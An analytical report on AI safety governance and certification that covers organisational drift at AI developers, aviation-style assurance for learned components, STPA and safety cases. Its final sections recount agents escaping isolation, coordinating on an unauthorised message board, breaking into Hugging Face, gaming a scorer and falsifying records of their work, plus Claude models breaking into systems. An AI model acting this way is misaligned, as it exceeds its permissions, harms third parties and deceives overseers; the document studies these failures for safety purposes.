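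Past success gives AI developers false assurance when a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release. The developer becomes more confident in both the model and the tests, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model, even though that model is more capable. Barkett and colleagues cite the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 as a sign that this danger is real. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concedes that the incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing (isolating models from other systems) as its only protection.

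Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way important facts fail to reach the people who decide, even if nobody hides them, because work is divided among teams and information has to pass up a hierarchy. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who left AI companies and complained publicly that products came first. These are first-hand accounts, but people who resign in protest may not be typical of their colleagues.

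A recent change at Anthropic bears more directly on this mechanism. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, it had to share them with all staff with regular security clearance, but those staff now receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive. Structural secrecy often develops from restrictions that, like this one, have good reasons behind them.

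The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight, which Barkett and colleagues think may be the most advanced. They compare developers' self-assessment to Boeing's delegated certification. AI developers never had a strong regulator, though, and outside access grew in 2026, so "erosion" is not quite the right word. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is still less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

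Barkett and colleagues chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They accept that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. A review they cite of 33 studies found signs of drift in every industry it examined, including aviation. Since airlines have a very good safety record, drift may be common in organisations that never suffer a catastrophe.

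### Telling drift from learning

Barkett and colleagues also concede that they cannot prove AI developers are drifting, because the full evidence appears only after a failure. Resignations, revised safety policies and gaps between test results and real behaviour all fit the theory, but they could also appear in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. AI developers are far more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing were. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough if an organisation's structure stays the same, but admit that this is hard to verify.

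They propose a partial test. If a company is learning, its policy revisions should follow new safety information, and its danger thresholds should become stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to competitors should become more entrenched. They leave the test itself to future work, but Anthropic's published changelog is detailed enough for a first attempt:

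| Date | Revision | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments at least every six months instead of every three | The shorter deadline favoured frequent tests over thorough ones | Looser |
| October 2024 | Staff must make a positive case that a model is well short of a danger threshold, instead of relying on preset tests | Preset tests may miss new risks | Puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed |
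| May 2025 | A security standard excludes more kinds of insider threat | The relevant dangers depend little on theft by insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Removal of the pledge to pause | One company cannot keep the industry's risk low by itself | Looser |
| April 2026 | The trust that helps oversee Anthropic can request outside reviews of risk reports | None given | Stricter |

The stated reasons can't show whether a company is drifting, because people in a drifting organisation sincerely believe their reasons too. The timing is better evidence. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put it into effect. A company that relaxes a requirement just as it has to meet it may be drifting, but people also tend to discover that a rule is badly drafted when they first have to apply it.

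### Anthropic's pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to "temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition".

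The uncertainty about thresholds is new safety information, and the difficulty of the strongest safeguards partly is too. The other reasons concern politics and competitors. Anthropic also warns in its policy that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a competitive danger it expected but had not yet faced.

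The history of the pledge's escape clause is stronger evidence of drift. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and commits to more only if it has a clear lead or its competitors also have strong safeguards. The emergency exception had become the normal arrangement, much as Barkett and colleagues would expect of a drifting company.

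Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision fairly favourably. It lowered none of the existing safeguards, and they point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force a costly pause. NASA also faced ambiguous evidence and a costly consequence when it kept reinterpreting the damaged seals. An openly weaker promise may leave less room for drift than a strict one that nobody wants to trigger.

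Anthropic has also made progress on some of the public goals it introduced with the new policy. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months early, though it judged the result itself.

The test proposed by Barkett and colleagues also leaves out the possibility that Anthropic made a deliberate trade-off. Normalization happens without people noticing, but Anthropic published what it was giving up and why. This is closer to the calculator model, although a company can make such a calculation for moral reasons. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. They could be right even if Vaughan's theory does not apply. If the trade-off was deliberate, rules that bind every competitor would do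 more than training staff to notice drift, because staff already knew what they were choosing.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses fit the learning explanation better. In August 2026 the company slowed its most advanced training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI also moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%.

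OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. By then OpenAI had barred internet access, set teams of AI agents to try to escape and fixed the flaws they found. The company says the pause set it back against competitors, and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

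But NASA also responded to its anomalies. It examined the damaged seals, applied a fix and flew again, and each safe return made the fix look adequate. Pausing, patching and resuming could become the same kind of routine unless the standard for resuming rises and someone independent checks the repairs. OpenAI has raised its standard by requiring a safety review before a model can advance from one stage of development to the next. The independent checks are less complete. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

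Anthropic's delay is harder to classify. In November, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would postpone training its next model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports a delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and it did not follow an obvious move by a competitor.

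If Anthropic is learning, it may have acted on what it already knew, including more than 18,000 security issues it had found and fixed in its own systems. A drifting organisation would be unlikely to hold back before anything had gone wrong. A sceptic could reply that Anthropic could easily afford to wait, since KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that the company had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. Amodei also used the essay to call for laws that would slow his competitors. Still, six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

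### Recognising a deviation

This lesson depends less than the others on how engineers made the component. The faults at NASA, Three Mile Island and Boeing involved a rubber seal, a valve and hand-written software, but schedule pressure or a reassuring record can mislead people about any of these, or about a neural network. The remedies don't require readable code either. Barkett and colleagues recommend that the people who can stop a release report to managers who are not responsible for the schedule. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and produce new safety evidence for each generation of models.

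Learned components make deviations harder to recognise. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the erosion, but Barkett and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour is a worrying anomaly or normal. If an agent finds a folder locked and looks for another way to reach the file, whether this is useful persistence or unauthorised access depends on what its user would have allowed, which the user may never have said.

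Developers do publish some norms. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admitted current models do not yet fully reflect it. Another shortfall is not very alarming when everyone already expects models to fall short of the document.

People can also explain a deviation away by giving it a familiar name. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, according to a critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Even if a misconfiguration made the break-ins possible, it did not explain why the models went as far as they did.

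As with effective compute, small increases in bad behaviour can add up if a developer compares each model only with the one before. A rejected model can also distort the comparison by making its replacement look good. A developer can guard against both problems by setting a maximum rate of unauthorised actions before testing begins and keeping it for later versions. Its staff would still have to decide which actions count as unauthorised, and their judgement can drift as well.

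## Extending certification standards to learned components

Aviation authorities specify in advance what evidence a new product needs, which limits how far judgement can drift. Their standards assume hand-written software, but many engineers and regulators believe they can extend those standards to learned components instead of replacing them. The first principle in the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is to use existing requirements and methods for AI except where they prove inadequate.

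The main argument for this position is that most of a system with a learned component is conventional. An aircraft that carries a neural network also has sensors, wiring, ordinary software and pilots, and established methods cover these. The FAA expects its regulations for aircraft systems to work for frozen networks too, because the regulations require a system to perform its intended function and keep the risk from failures acceptable, however engineers built it. The gap is in the more detailed software guidance, which calls for engineers to trace code to requirements.

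### The W-shaped process

EASA's method for filling this gap is learning assurance. In a 2021 paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency reasoned that assurance should shift towards the data and the learning process. It expected the main difficulty to be guaranteeing that a model performs adequately on data it has not seen.

Engineers often draw a conventional project as a V. The left side descends from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right side climbs back up through tests, each of which checks the requirements at the same height. EASA adds another V for data and training, which turns the drawing into a W:

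1. The team writes requirements for the component, mostly as performance figures, and defines the operational design domain in which it must achieve them.
2. It collects and labels data, checks that they are correct and represent the whole domain, and sets some aside for testing.
3. It chooses a type of model and a training method, records both choices, and trains the model.
4. It tests the trained model on the data it set aside. This completes the first V.
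5. It converts the model into software for the aircraft's computer and checks that the conversion has not changed the model's behaviour by more than a stated amount.
6. It tests the installed component against the requirements from the first step, and confirms that it managed the data properly throughout. The usual tests of the whole aircraft system follow.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on EASA's latest guidance, the agency also uses the operational design domain as what it calls a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't link an output to a rule that produced it, but they can show that it occurred under conditions the component was built to handle. This link is much weaker, and it depends on how well the domain is described.

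### A helicopter that estimates its own weight

Helicopters have no on-board sensor for their total weight. The usual figure is a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warnings and help operators decide when to replace mechanical parts. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the weight during take-off. Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA developed the software using data from Airbus's worldwide fleet. The team assumed that a safety assessment would put the estimator at level C, which covers failures with "major" effects.

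The network's inputs are 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power, recorded twice a second for 12.5 seconds. Each has a physical range, so the team could define the operational design domain as a set of limits and write ordinary rules that mark the estimate as invalid when an input falls outside them. A pedestrian detector's domain can't be defined as easily by limits on its inputs.

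Nobody could specify the right weight for every combination of inputs, so Valot and colleagues specified the average error. If $y_i$ is the true weight on take-off $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the estimate, and $W_{\max}$ the helicopter's maximum take-off weight, the requirement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|y_i-\hat{y}_i|}{W_{\max}} < 3\%.$$

The estimates also had to explain more than 80% of the variation in weight. On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% and the estimates explained 84.9% of the variation. To allow for chance, the team randomly resampled the test results 10,000 times and recalculated both figures each time. This gave 99% confidence that the average error in use would be below 2% if future take-offs resemble the test data.

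The first requirement limits only the average error, so the estimate could be wrong by 20% on one take-off in 100 if the errors on the others averaged less than about 2.8%. The second penalises large errors more heavily but doesn't cap any single one. Both treat underestimates and overestimates alike, although a terrain-warning system that underestimates the weight might overestimate how fast the helicopter can climb. Because there is no on-board weight sensor, the "true" weights must come from another source, whose errors would affect both the training and the tests.

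The team could prove that no permitted input would produce an intermediate value in the network too large for the computer to store. An overflow of this kind destroyed Ariane 5. Each part of the network multiplies and adds numbers, so engineers can calculate the range of its output from the ranges of its inputs. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, then $2x_1-3x_2$ must lie between −3 and 2. The team replaced some of the network's usual functions with ones whose output stays between 0 and 1, then calculated the ranges layer by layer. The proof rules out overflow, but it doesn't show that the network's estimates are accurate.

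Moving the network to an aircraft computer introduced another possible source of error. Valot and colleagues required the installed version to give bit-for-bit the same output as the trained one, so that the accuracy results would apply to both. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format passed. The ninth failed because its compiler merged multiplication and addition into one operation, which rounds differently. A stricter compiler setting fixed the problem.

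The parameters are in a separate file, so the team can retrain the network without changing the code. If the new parameters stay within preset bounds, the code's protection against overflow should still hold, but the team would have to repeat the accuracy tests. Under DO-178C, engineers should verify the behaviour that such a file produces, but here they can do so only statistically.

The project leaves several gaps. One requirement is that a tiny change in the inputs must never noticeably change the estimate, but the team checked this on samples rather than proving it for every input. It measured typical running time but left the worst case to a full certification project. The complete system would also have a second model to recognise unfamiliar combinations of inputs. That model learns without labelled answers, a method that the planned joint standard for machine learning in aviation doesn't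 yet cover.

### What remains of DO-178C

The helicopter project shows how much of the conventional software standard can survive:

| Conventional practice | For a learned component | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing ordinary code against its requirements | Survives | Test the code that scales the inputs with normal, borderline and out-of-range values |
| Measuring running time, controlling versions and checking stored data for corruption | Survives | Apply the usual methods, with the parameters as a separate item |
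| Checking that the code matches the design | Survives in part | Inspect the algorithm and compare the installed model's outputs with the trained model's |
| Stating the right output for each input | Replaced | Set limits on statistical error within the operational design domain |
| Tracing each part of the design to a requirement | Replaced by something weaker | Keep records of the data and training, and declare the conditions of use |
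| Using structural coverage to find behaviour nobody asked for | No substitute | Run more tests |
| Listing each way the logic can fail, and the effects | No full substitute | Run stress tests on the component, system and aircraft |

The FAA suggests the stress tests in the last row because engineers may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. They can analyse the effects of a wrong weight estimate without knowing what would cause it, but they can't show that they have found every cause.

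### The rules in late 2026

Most of the new rules are still drafts. The EU's AI Act requires aviation rules to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account, and in November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, in response. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that could later extend to other areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply this general framework to the regulations for each area. When EASA (2026) summarised its AI work for a conference of aviation authorities in September, it listed the first notice but no second one.

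EASA also publishes concept papers, which set out what it expects from developers before formal rules exist. They are not binding in themselves, but EASA says it already applies them to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product. Issue 02 covered machine learning that assists people or works with them under their supervision. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from a store of written knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", where the person overseeing an operation may be elsewhere or absent.

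The blog post on Issue 03 describes a proposal to let EASA reduce a system's assurance level by one step if the system clearly makes flying safer overall, which could lower the evidence required. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. This is reasonable for something like a better terrain warning, since excessive demands could keep a useful product off aircraft. But the developer would first have to demonstrate the benefit, and if the evidence about the component is weak, so is the evidence of the benefit.

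The joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to supply the detailed process. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, gave a target publication date of June 2026. The first American ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European working group, lists the standard as a draft due by 31 December 2026, so it appears to have missed the June target.

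The draft presented in 2025 covers only frozen models trained on labelled examples, and only up to level C or its equivalents in air traffic management. It excludes information security and human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in separate reports. A component could therefore meet the standard even if pilots had never heard of it, as happened with MCAS. Other aviation rules would still apply to the crew's role.

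### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA can approve learned AI, which does not change in service, as part of an aircraft's design and then monitor it like other equipment. The developer can train a new version on flight data, but must show that each version is safe before installing it. This limits how often the developer can release updates.

This approach doesn't work for learning AI, which continues to change, because the model in the air may differ from the one that was tested. Developers would need evidence that the learning process itself can't make the system unsafe. The FAA considers this a research problem that may require new regulations, perhaps with periodic certification.

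The FAA's principles also advise against describing AI as a person. Calling a system a copilot may confuse people about who is responsible for it and lead them to expect it to fail in the ways a person would. The FAA holds the designer responsible unless the law provides otherwise. It also wants developers to gain experience where failures do less harm, such as in experimental aircraft and small drones, before they use AI on airliners.

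### The route for cars

The car industry has dealt with the same gap by supplementing ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctions, with other standards. One of these, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that occur when nothing is broken but the system's design or performance isn't good enough for the situation. Uber's test car in Tempe, for example, reported no fault while it repeatedly misclassified the woman it hit. ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers redesign the system to deal with the known hazards and use simulation and road tests to look for unknown ones. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is again hard to establish from a limited number of test miles.

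ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Like EASA's process, it covers requirements, data, training, testing and monitoring in service. It places more weight on an argument that the evidence is sufficient, whereas the aviation standard mainly sets objectives that become stricter as the effects of failure get worse. The car approach can accommodate a new type of model more easily, but it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. It is also less settled, because ISO publishes a PAS, or "publicly available specification", before it has the agreement needed for a full standard.

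### How far the methods reach

The limit at level C roughly matches what testing can support. Aviation usually allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. Under the $3/n$ rule, showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, which is a lot but possible across a fleet. It would take 30 million hours for a hazardous failure and 3 billion for a catastrophic one. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the level C limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and plan to cover more types of learning in a second edition.

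This protection relies on a correct hazard assessment. Boeing rated an erroneous MCAS activation "major", which corresponds to level C, for most of the aircraft's flight envelope, but it turned out to be catastrophic. A company that similarly underestimated the hazard of a learned component could apply the new standard to a function that the standard was meant to exclude.

Run-time assurance may also let developers use a learned component in a more critical function if a suitable monitor and fallback exist.

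Large general-purpose models fit the process badly at almost every step. The helicopter's inputs have 14 known ranges, but a language model accepts any text, so engineers can't define its operational design domain with a few limits. An aircraft company that buys a model usually can't inspect all the training data, and the supplier may have trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, which the first edition of ED-324 doesn't cover. A requirement for identical outputs is also hard to meet if the model runs on shared servers and the supplier updates it.

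A narrow task removes some of these difficulties. Suppose a language model monitors air traffic control radio and suggests the next frequency, which the pilot confirms. Engineers can list the valid frequencies, test the model on recorded radio calls and measure its error rate, much as Valot and colleagues did. They would still lack evidence about how the supplier trained the model. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's latest draft allows such off-the-shelf models only with strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance.

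Language models fit the existing rules much better as tools for writing conventional software. EASA proposes that an AI tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify everything it produces. If a model drafts a flight-control law, engineers can trace the code to its requirements, review it line by line and test it under DO-178C, as they would a colleague's code. They would have to complete all of these checks even if the draft looked convincing.

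## Whether learned components need a new approach to safety

Standards such as ED-324 specify the evidence a developer must produce about a component. Three other schools of thought hold that this leaves out something important. For one it is the system around the component, for another it is the reasoning that connects the evidence to a claim of safety, and for the third it is the chance that a capable agent will work against the checks placed on it.

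### Safety as a property of the whole system

System safety, the engineering tradition in which Leveson works, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this tradition to AI, starting from Leveson's lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed even though its software reliably did what its designers had asked.

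Dobbe gives an example from the Netherlands, where a risk-classification algorithm played a part in a scandal over childcare benefits. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He argues that if the designers had modelled what a false accusation does to a family, they would have seen the need for a proper way to contest one. A more accurate algorithm would have accused fewer innocent families, but those families would still have had no proper way to contest the accusation.

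If safety depends on the whole system, hazard analysis applies however engineers made the component. The best-known method in this tradition is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. It has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. They turn each hazard into a constraint on the system.
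2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part, with which commands and on the basis of what feedback.
3. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might do this, such as a false picture of what it controls.

Suppose the system is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The loss is an injured person, and the hazard is a car too close to someone to stop. The driver and the braking software both control the brakes, and the learned detector gives the software its feedback. The manufacturer also belongs in the control structure, because it changes the software through updates and receives crash reports. For the command "brake", the third and fourth steps might produce this:

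| Unsafe command | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car drives on towards someone in the road | The detector misses her, or an update has made it worse at night |
| Given when it should not be | The car brakes hard on a clear motorway | The detector reports a person on a billboard |
| Given too late | The car brakes but cannot stop in time | The software waits for several frames to agree |
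| Stopped too soon | The car moves off while she is still crossing | The detector loses her for a few frames |

Each row leads to further constraints. For example, the car must never go too fast to stop within the distance at which the detector reliably finds people. If that distance is 30 metres in rain, the software reacts in 0.3 seconds and the wet road allows braking at 5 metres per second squared, the speed $v$ must satisfy

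$$0.3v + \frac{v^2}{2\times 5} \le 30,$$

which gives about 15.9 metres per second, or 35 mph. Engineers can write this limit as ordinary code and verify it without knowing why the detector misses anyone.

But the figure of 30 metres has to come from tests of the detector, because STPA identifies which errors matter and does not measure how often they happen. Leveson prefers not to express safety as a probability, and Dobbe correctly adds that training a model to make errors less likely can never guarantee that its output stays safe. However, a detector will always make some errors, and someone has to decide how many the car can tolerate. System safety therefore needs statistical evidence, even though its proponents warn against relying on it.

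STPA also works best when analysts can list the commands. A car has only a few, such as steering, braking and accelerating, but an agent with a computer can run any program it can write. In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to such a case, using a published sketch of how an AI company might control an agent that could leak the company's secrets. He listed unsafe control actions and concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He did this on paper for a hypothetical company, so his work shows that analysts can apply STPA to frontier AI, but not that doing so prevents accidents.

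### Arguing that a system is safe

A hazard analysis produces constraints, and someone then has to show that the finished system meets them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

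For the car, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe around pedestrians on city streets in daylight. The argument divides this into smaller claims, for example, that the detector finds people at 30 metres. Test results support that claim only if the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive, so the safety case must also justify that assumption, which a list of required tests can leave unstated.

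Breaking up the argument also reveals how doubts accumulate. If the main claim depends on ten smaller ones, each has a 95% chance of being true and the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

A reader who checks the claims one at a time may find every one convincing and still come away too confident in the whole.

AMLAS, which Habli and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, is one of two documents that adapt safety cases to learned components. It guides a developer through six stages: defining the component's role, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and installing it. Much of the evidence is the same as in EASA's learning assurance, but AMLAS also provides a template at each stage for arguing that the evidence is sufficient. It starts from the system's hazards, so the developer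 first needs to identify them with a method like STPA.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, covers the whole product. It requires the manufacturer to write a safety case covering a long list of topics, which an independent assessor examines, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark. The manufacturer must also choose indicators that would reveal a false claim once the vehicles are in use. If the manufacturer claims that the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the cars on the road miss one in 1,000, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt.

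Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier models in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

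Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments, which it calls sketches because a full case could run to hundreds of pages. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, and would ideally like the case to set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. That is difficult because testing can prove little about rare events.

OpenAI went further after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities bring unexpected behaviour and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines:

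- Developers should stop rewarding models that cheat on their training tasks.
- They should set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested.
- They should keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards.
- A high-priority alarm should automatically pause the affected run before it leads to harm.

These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the release of the finished model. They are also mostly a list of good practices, whereas a safety case would have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable if they are followed. In November OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

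Leveson objected to safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI. In a 2011 paper she argued that they invite confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The standard example is a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that careful work would have exposed the fire risk.

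Confirmation bias can affect any process in which the developer gathers the evidence, including certification under DO-178C. A safety case at least records the reasoning, but this helps only if a critic has the time, expertise and independence to challenge it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI would have several senior managers review each case, each with a veto. That is better than approval by one manager, but they all work for the company that wants to train the model. A separate team assigned to refute the case would answer Leveson's objection more directly.

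### The break-in at Hugging Face

The third school argues that capable agents need new methods, because classical engineering assumes that a component does not work against its checks. A bent angle-of-attack vane gives a wrong reading, but it does not adjust that reading to get past the software that compares it with the other vane. The best evidence that an agent might work against its checks comes from July 2026.

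OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had cut the agents off from the internet and meant them to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions through weaknesses in a service they shared. They left one another messages, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

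METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The behavior seems to have started with impossible tasks. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to get a passing score without doing them. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and tasks from that group made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

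OpenAI's explanation of the agents' attack on Hugging Face emphasises the search for solutions, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they kept going because they had read that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

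The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a message from another agent as permission and continued. Some refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

Some agents also tampered with the records of their own work. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated were false in places, all on a small scale. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its scorers and monitors. The two statements may refer to different records. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside METR's scope.

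METR's investigation had other limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information. They had too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and identified four causes in the models' behaviour: cheating to gain rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. It also blamed missing safeguards. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though designing a monitor is easier once the incident has happened.

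### Whether agents break the old assumptions

The incident supports the claim that an agent can work against a check. This changes what a test of a barrier means. Suppose one agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way through. The chance that at least one of 1,200 such agents finds it is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1200} \approx 70\%.$$

An agent that finds a gap in the barrier can tell the others, and then all of them can use it, whereas an engineer would expect ordinary random faults to let only one or two through. Engineers who had tested the barrier on one agent at a time would have missed this and reported that it held 99.9% of the time.

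Security engineers would find nothing new in this, because they have always dealt with opponents who search for gaps and share what they find. In its technical report, OpenAI similarly concludes that old principles, such as giving each program only the access it needs, remain as vital as ever. It also recommends several independent controls, on the assumption that any one of them may fail.

Much of what went wrong was also familiar. OpenAI had given supposedly isolated agents shared login details for a common service, and in May agents used them to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the test and the message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a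 related outage in early July did not know how the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

An STPA analyst would call this a control action that nobody took because feedback did not reach the right people, as in the 2003 blackout. Preventing these failures requires better isolation and clearer authority to stop a test, neither of which needs a new theory of safety.

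Security engineering fits certification less well in one respect, because it normally protects a trusted system from an attacker, whereas certification is how people decide whether to trust the system. If the component itself is the adversary, it produces much of the evidence used to judge it, including its written reasoning and its behaviour in tests, which it may recognise as tests.

The nearest precedent is the disloyal employee. A bank may require two people to approve a large payment, because two employees are unlikely to be dishonest in the same way at the same time. A second copy of a model offers much less protection, because a common cause can make both copies fail. The July agents even cooperated with agents working on different tasks.

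Developers also shape the adversary in a way that a bank does not. OpenAI found that probing of the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. When the probing produced a better score, training reinforced it. A flawed check in training can therefore make the finished agent better at defeating checks.

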